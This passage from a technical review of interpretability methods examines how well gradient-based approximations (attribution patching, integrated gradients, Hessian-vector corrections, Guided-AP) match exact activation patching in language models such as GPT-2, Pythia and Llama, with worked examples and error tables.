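These results do not apply directly to relevance patching, which used the ordinary gradient throughout attention in the published IOI experiments. Masking a token also differs from replacing an internal activation, and it can put the model in an unusual state. But even the better variant's correlation of 0.52 leaves almost three quarters of the variation in the exact effects unexplained.

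### The case for the rules

The deletion results favour AttnLRP on SST, as did the deletion and insertion tests by Achtibat and colleagues. On IMDB, constant weights did better. Combining the two methods may work better still. On SST, using AttnLRP's rules in the first two layers and constant weights in the other ten gave a gap of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.53, both higher than either method gave alone.

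The last row of the table shows that the exact effects of removing single tokens gave the smallest deletion gap on both datasets. On IMDB, the gap was less than half as large as AttnLRP's. This leave-one-out method ranks two words low if either can substitute for the other, which is the same problem as with redundant attention scores. Shares of a total can do better because they describe what all the inputs contribute together. They may therefore be preferable to single-patch effects for finding which parts of a model jointly produce a behaviour.

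Edin and colleagues make this choice deliberately in GIM. They found that freezing the normalization scale and halving the gradient at products together improve token rankings much more than either does alone. The comparison with zero would explain this, since a path through the network conserves the total only if every step on the path conserves it.

A method can rank components well for joint removal and still estimate their single effects poorly. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. GIM did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For IOI, the error rose from 18% to 55% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 31% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang describe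 only GIM's change to the softmax in their setup, so these figures may not reflect the frozen scale or the half-rule. They did not include relevance patching in the comparison.

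## Can second-order terms or a few exact patches correct the remaining error?

Attribution patching and relevance patching both take their coefficients from the unpatched run, so neither accounts for how the slope changes as the activation moves to its patched value. Gradients at several points or a second derivative can capture some of this change. Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the others. The second derivative reduces the median error from 42% to 14% for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and from 5% to 1% for its heads. For a single component, however, such corrections take more compute than an exact patch. They save compute only if many components share the same passes, and sharing changes what the correction measures.

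### Gradients along the path of the patch

Move the activation gradually from a to a + δ, and let t be the fraction of the way it has gone. The slope of the metric with respect to t is ∇f(a + tδ) · δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up this slope over the whole path gives the exact effect:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + tδ) · δ dt

This is the method of integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced for the inputs of a network. One example in the paper is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of that path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the step of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

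In practice, one averages the gradient over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

For a product, two points are enough. If a patch moves both factors, the slope of ab along the path is

(b + tΔb) · Δa + (a + tΔa) · Δb.

This slope is linear in t, so its average over the path equals the average of its values at the two ends. With a = 2 and b = 3, setting both factors to zero gives a slope of −12 at the start and 0 at the end. These average to −6, which is the exact change in the product. The same holds for any function with no terms above second order.

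Averaging the gradient estimates at the two ends is not exact when the gate has an activation function. In the earlier SwiGLU example, the gate's input rose from −3 to 2 while the other factor rose from 1 to 3, and the hidden value changed by +5.43. The gradient estimates at the two ends are −0.73 and +19.89, which average 9.58. Averaging the estimates at five evenly spaced points between the ends gives 5.38.

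For a single component, the obstacle is compute, because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. The forward pass at the end of the path is the exact patch, so computing a gradient there already gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang estimate that using 10 points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

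### Moving many components together

Integrated gradients can take less compute when components that do not depend on one another, such as features at the same place in the network, share the runs along the path. The number of runs then grows with the number of points and the depth of the network instead of the number of features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues scored autoencoder features in Pythia-70M this way, with 10 points per path. They also compared estimates with exact patches on 30 inputs. Plain gradients were generally accurate but underestimated the effects of the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved these estimates considerably.

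*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) moves the whole prompt from its corrupted version to its clean version in m steps and computes gradients for every connection in the model at each step. This takes m times as long as computing the plain gradient, however many connections there are. It also solves the problem with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero in the unpatched run but not further along the path.

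When all components move together, however, the result for each one is its share of a joint change. In the example with a = 2 and b = 3, setting a alone to zero changes the product by −6. If both factors go to zero together, b averages 1.5 along the path, so a is credited with 1.5 · (−2) = −3. The half-rule also gives −3 for the same patch. A researcher looking for a circuit may want this share, but it differs from the effect of patching a alone.

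### The second-order correction

The Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction of Zhang and Wang stays at the unpatched activation and adds the leading term of the error, ½ δᵀHδ. The Hessian H can be enormous. For one 768-entry residual vector it has 589,824 entries. But the correction needs only the curvature in the direction of the patch, which takes two backward passes:

```
g         = grad(metric, a, keep_graph=True)   # first backward pass
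slope     = dot(g, delta)
curvature = dot(grad(slope, a), delta)         # second backward pass
estimate  = slope + 0.5 * curvature
```

The first pass computes the ordinary gradient and keeps a record of how it did so. The dot product of the gradient with δ is the plain estimate. The second pass differentiates this estimate with respect to a, which gives Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ with δ, or ½δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

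For the product ab with both factors going to zero, the plain estimate is −12 and the correction is +6, so the result is exact. For other functions, the correction can overshoot because the curvature at the start need not persist. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each one:

Δ ≈ Σₖ [∇f(aₖ) · s + ½ sᵀH(aₖ)s], with s = δ/K and aₖ = a + (k − 1)s.

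With K steps, the bound on the remaining error falls from L‖δ‖³/6 to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25. The table applies both versions to examples from earlier sections. Its numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Patch | Exact change | Plain gradient | One HVP step | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization: replace (3, 4) by (5, 0) | −0.40 | +0.16 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
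| Normalization: add (−8, 6) | −0.95 | −0.40 | −3.20 | −1.00 |
| Normalization: add a tenth of (−8, 6) | −0.066 | −0.040 | −0.068 | −0.066 |
| GELU: input from −3 to 2 | +1.96 | −0.06 | −0.45 | +1.97 |

One step works well for the small patch and at least corrects the sign when (5, 0) replaces (3, 4). For the long perpendicular patch, it is far worse than the plain gradient because the normalization curve bends sharply at first and then levels off. It also makes the estimate worse for the GELU neuron, because the curve bends slightly downward at −3 and bends upward only further along. Five steps fix all of these cases. But every step after the first requires a run with the component moved partway, so for a single component the multi-step version again takes more computation than an exact patch.

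The one-step version can handle all components in one additional pass, which Zhang and Wang give as the reason it scales to large models. They multiply the full Hessian by the patch differences of all components at once and read off each component's part, which includes the component's own curvature and δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every other component j. For the product ab, the batched correction for setting a to zero is +3 instead of 0. This changes a correct estimate of −6 to −3, the share that integrated gradients give when both factors move.

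These interaction terms can be large. Zhang and colleagues measured them in Qwen3-8B on IOI, with all 1,152 heads included. For the median head, the root of the summed squares of its interaction terms was 77 times the head's own curvature. If the terms' signs are unrelated, their sum in a batched correction would typically be about as large as that root. Zhang and Wang nevertheless report accurate corrections for heads in other models. Either the interactions are weaker in those models, or those corrections were computed one head at a time.

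### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang first tested the one-step correction on prompts in which they had replaced one token with a random one. The table gives median relative errors over all the components they patched.

| Patched activation | Model | Plain gradient | One HVP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
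| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| MLP layer outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The gains are large even for whole residual vectors, where patches are big and a second-order correction might overshoot. But a median reveals little about the components that matter most, so the average error was also measured on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

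| Model and task | Plain gradient | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps remove 82% of the error on IOI, but on Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches in Pythia-410M are too large for a second-order expansion around the starting point, as with the vector (−8, 6). Five steps on that model bring the error only slightly below that of the plain gradient.

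The errors in the last column are puzzling because, with enough points, integrated gradients for one head should reproduce its exact effect. The error is still 41% for facts in Gemma-2-2B, and on Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of 10 left the IOI error at 18.5%. Five-step HVP and integrated gradients also agree to within about a percentage point in all three rows where both are available, so the two methods seem to converge to nearly the same value, which differs from the exact patch. More steps would probably not close that gap. It could arise if the experiment set up the gradient path differently from the exact patches, but Zhang and Wang do not discuss this.

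The correction can identify an important component that the plain gradient ranks too low. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which attends to the previous token in IOI prompts, has an exact effect of 0.77, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. The plain gradient estimates 0.17 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Such cases were few. The top 20 heads by plain gradient already included 19 of the true top 20, and the correction added the missing one, which was this head. The rank correlation over all heads stayed at 0.57.

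### The reliability score

The size of the correction relative to the plain estimate serves as a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇f(a) · δ|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. The head in layer 4 had a score of 1.32, because the correction of 0.23 was larger than the original estimate of 0.17. The paper suggests treating estimates with a score above 0.3 as suspect.

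On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects made the score much better at separating good estimates from bad ones.

The score can also be low when the estimate is badly wrong. If a patch lowers a GELU neuron's input from 2 to −3, the plain estimate is −5.43 and the exact change is −1.96. The score is only 0.25 because the curvature at 2 is small. That curvature is also negative, so the correction moves the estimate further from the exact change, to −6.78. Both the score and the correction depend on the curve only at the start of the patch.

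Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with plain gradients and correcting only those with high scores. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute. But the score's numerator is twice the size of the correction, so a researcher who has computed the score already has the corrected estimate. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get several HVP steps or, better, an exact patch.

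### Does the error come from downstream curvature?

Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the network downstream of the patch, not the nonlinearity at the patched component. For heads and residual vectors, this is true almost by definition, since no activation function lies between the patched value and the residual stream. The conclusion is informative only for neurons patched before the activation function.

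Their evidence is that a correction based on the activation function alone fails. They write this local correction as ½ f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z the neuron's input, and report that it gives errors above 750%. But this formula estimates an error in the neuron's output, whereas the goal is to correct the metric. By the chain rule, the activation function's contribution to the error in the metric is

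½ M′ · f″(z) · δ²,

where M′ is the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. Neither their description of the method nor the appendix mentions this factor.

Leaving out M′ can produce large errors even if the metric is linear in the neuron's output. Suppose the metric rises by 0.01 for each unit of output, so M′ = 0.01, and a patch raises the neuron's input from 0 to 1, which raises its output by 0.84. The exact effect is 0.01 · 0.84 = 0.0084, and the plain estimate is 0.0050. With M′ included, the local correction adds 0.0040, for a total of 0.0090. Without M′, the correction adds 0.40, and the estimate is about 48 times the exact effect.

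The same omission weakens their comparison of curvatures, in which the whole path from neuron to metric was up to 66 times as curved as the activation function. A linear downstream network passes on the activation function's curvature in full, multiplied by the network's slope, M′, so a slope of 10 would give a ratio of 10. This contradicts their argument that the path to the metric inherits little of that curvature because most downstream operations are linear.

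Their error measurements support the opposite conclusion for neurons. As noted earlier, the median error is far lower after GELU than before it, although everything downstream is the same. The HVP correction also reduces the error much more before GELU. In Pythia-410M, it lowers the error from 35.2% to 11.7% before GELU, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% after it. For these neurons, most of the error that the correction removes must therefore come from the curvature of the neuron's own GELU.

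The exact effect is the same whether one patches before or after the activation function, but the estimate is more accurate after it. Patching after the function gives a median error of 4% with one backward pass, compared with 12% with two passes for patching before it and adding the second-order correction. A local correction, done correctly, would probably give much of the same improvement as the HVP, and it needs only M′, which the first backward pass already provides. Zhang and Wang did not test that version.

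### Comparisons with AtP\*, GIM and relevance patching

Zhang and Wang compared the correction with AtP\* and GIM, two methods that need no second derivative. They ran the comparison on Pythia-410M, using 20 prompts with a randomly replaced token.

| Method | Error, attention heads | Error, neurons before GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
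| One HVP step | 1.0% | 11.7% |

GIM helps here, although it usually increased the error on the five most important heads. The choice of prompts does not seem to explain the difference, because GIM also raised the top-five error from 69% to 75% on factual completion in the same Pythia model, where the prompts also had a random replacement token. More likely, GIM improves the estimates for typical heads, most of which have small effects, but distorts the estimates for the heads with the largest effects. It also made the top five heads harder to identify. For facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the plain gradient's top five included 46% of the true top five on average, while GIM's included 24%.

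They left out relevance patching because it works at a "different granularity". But it assigns a coefficient to every activation, just as attribution patching does, and other researchers have used it to score heads and single neurons. Comparing it with the HVP correction would be most informative for MLP outputs and the residual stream, because relevance patching had its best results there and plain gradients have errors of over 40%.

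### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

A few exact patches can improve many estimates if the estimates' errors have something in common. Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues' method, relies on the fact that errors on the same prompt tend to share a sign. In 43% to 51% of the prompt-layer pairs they tested in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors had the same sign.

For one prompt and one MLP layer, with a budget of 256 exact patches, the procedure is as follows:

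1. Compute the plain gradient estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the eight groups, and record the error of each estimate.
4. Add the median of these errors to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
5. Use the other 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

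For example, if estimates of five unmeasured effects are too low by 2, 3, 3 and 4 units and too high by 1, their absolute errors add up to 13. Raising all five estimates by the median of 3 leaves absolute errors of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 6.

The sample in step 3 has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which avoids the need for a separate sample. This made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine settings, and almost doubled the error for IOI in Gemma-2-9B. Using the mean instead of the median also did worse in all nine settings, because a few large errors dominate the mean.

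The natural alternative to Guided-AP is to use the whole compute budget for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. At the same running time, Guided-AP's average error in Gemma-2-9B was lower than this alternative's by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, where the budget covered 1% of the neurons in a layer, it was 14% to 18% lower.

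The next table compares several methods on 30 of the IOI prompts for Gemma-2-9B. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects, and the time is for one layer. The HVP and integrated gradient corrections apply to 256 neurons.

| Method | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One HVP step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
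| Five HVP steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five HVP steps or integrated gradients took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. One HVP step was faster than patching the entire layer, but it took seven times as long as exactly patching only the neurons with the largest estimates and gave a slightly higher error. These timings apply to isolated corrections for single neurons, whose plain estimates are already good after the activation function. There are fewer heads or residual vectors, so patching all of them exactly takes even less time.

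Guided-AP's advantage is small in absolute terms, since the plain gradient's total error was only 1.5%. The shift also does not help find the most important neurons, because it adds the same amount to every unmeasured estimate, and both Guided-AP and exact patches of the largest estimates identified nearly all of the top ten. The method is useful mainly when the sizes of many small effects matter, such as when summing over a whole layer.

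### Errors that recur across prompts

A component's error also tends to repeat across prompts, so exact patches on earlier prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on later ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged each measured head's errors, and added this average to the head's mean estimate over 100 new prompts.

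On factual completion, the error of the average effects fell by 75% in Qwen3-8B, with only 13% of the heads measured, and by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with only 18% measured. These reductions are relative to uncorrected gradient estimates, while the reductions of 17% to 26% on single prompts were relative to spending the same time on exact patches.

The same correction raised the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, and its benefit for subject-verb agreement was not statistically clear. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. The corrections may have failed this condition because of how the measurements were chosen. On each of the 50 prompts, the heads with the largest estimates were measured first, so a head's recorded errors came mostly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Choosing prompts at random for each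 head would avoid this bias but require more measurements on heads with little effect.

The 1,600 measurements also use compute that could go to exact patches on the new prompts. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues project that it becomes a better use of compute than exact patches after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, running exact patches where the estimates were largest was better in every setting.
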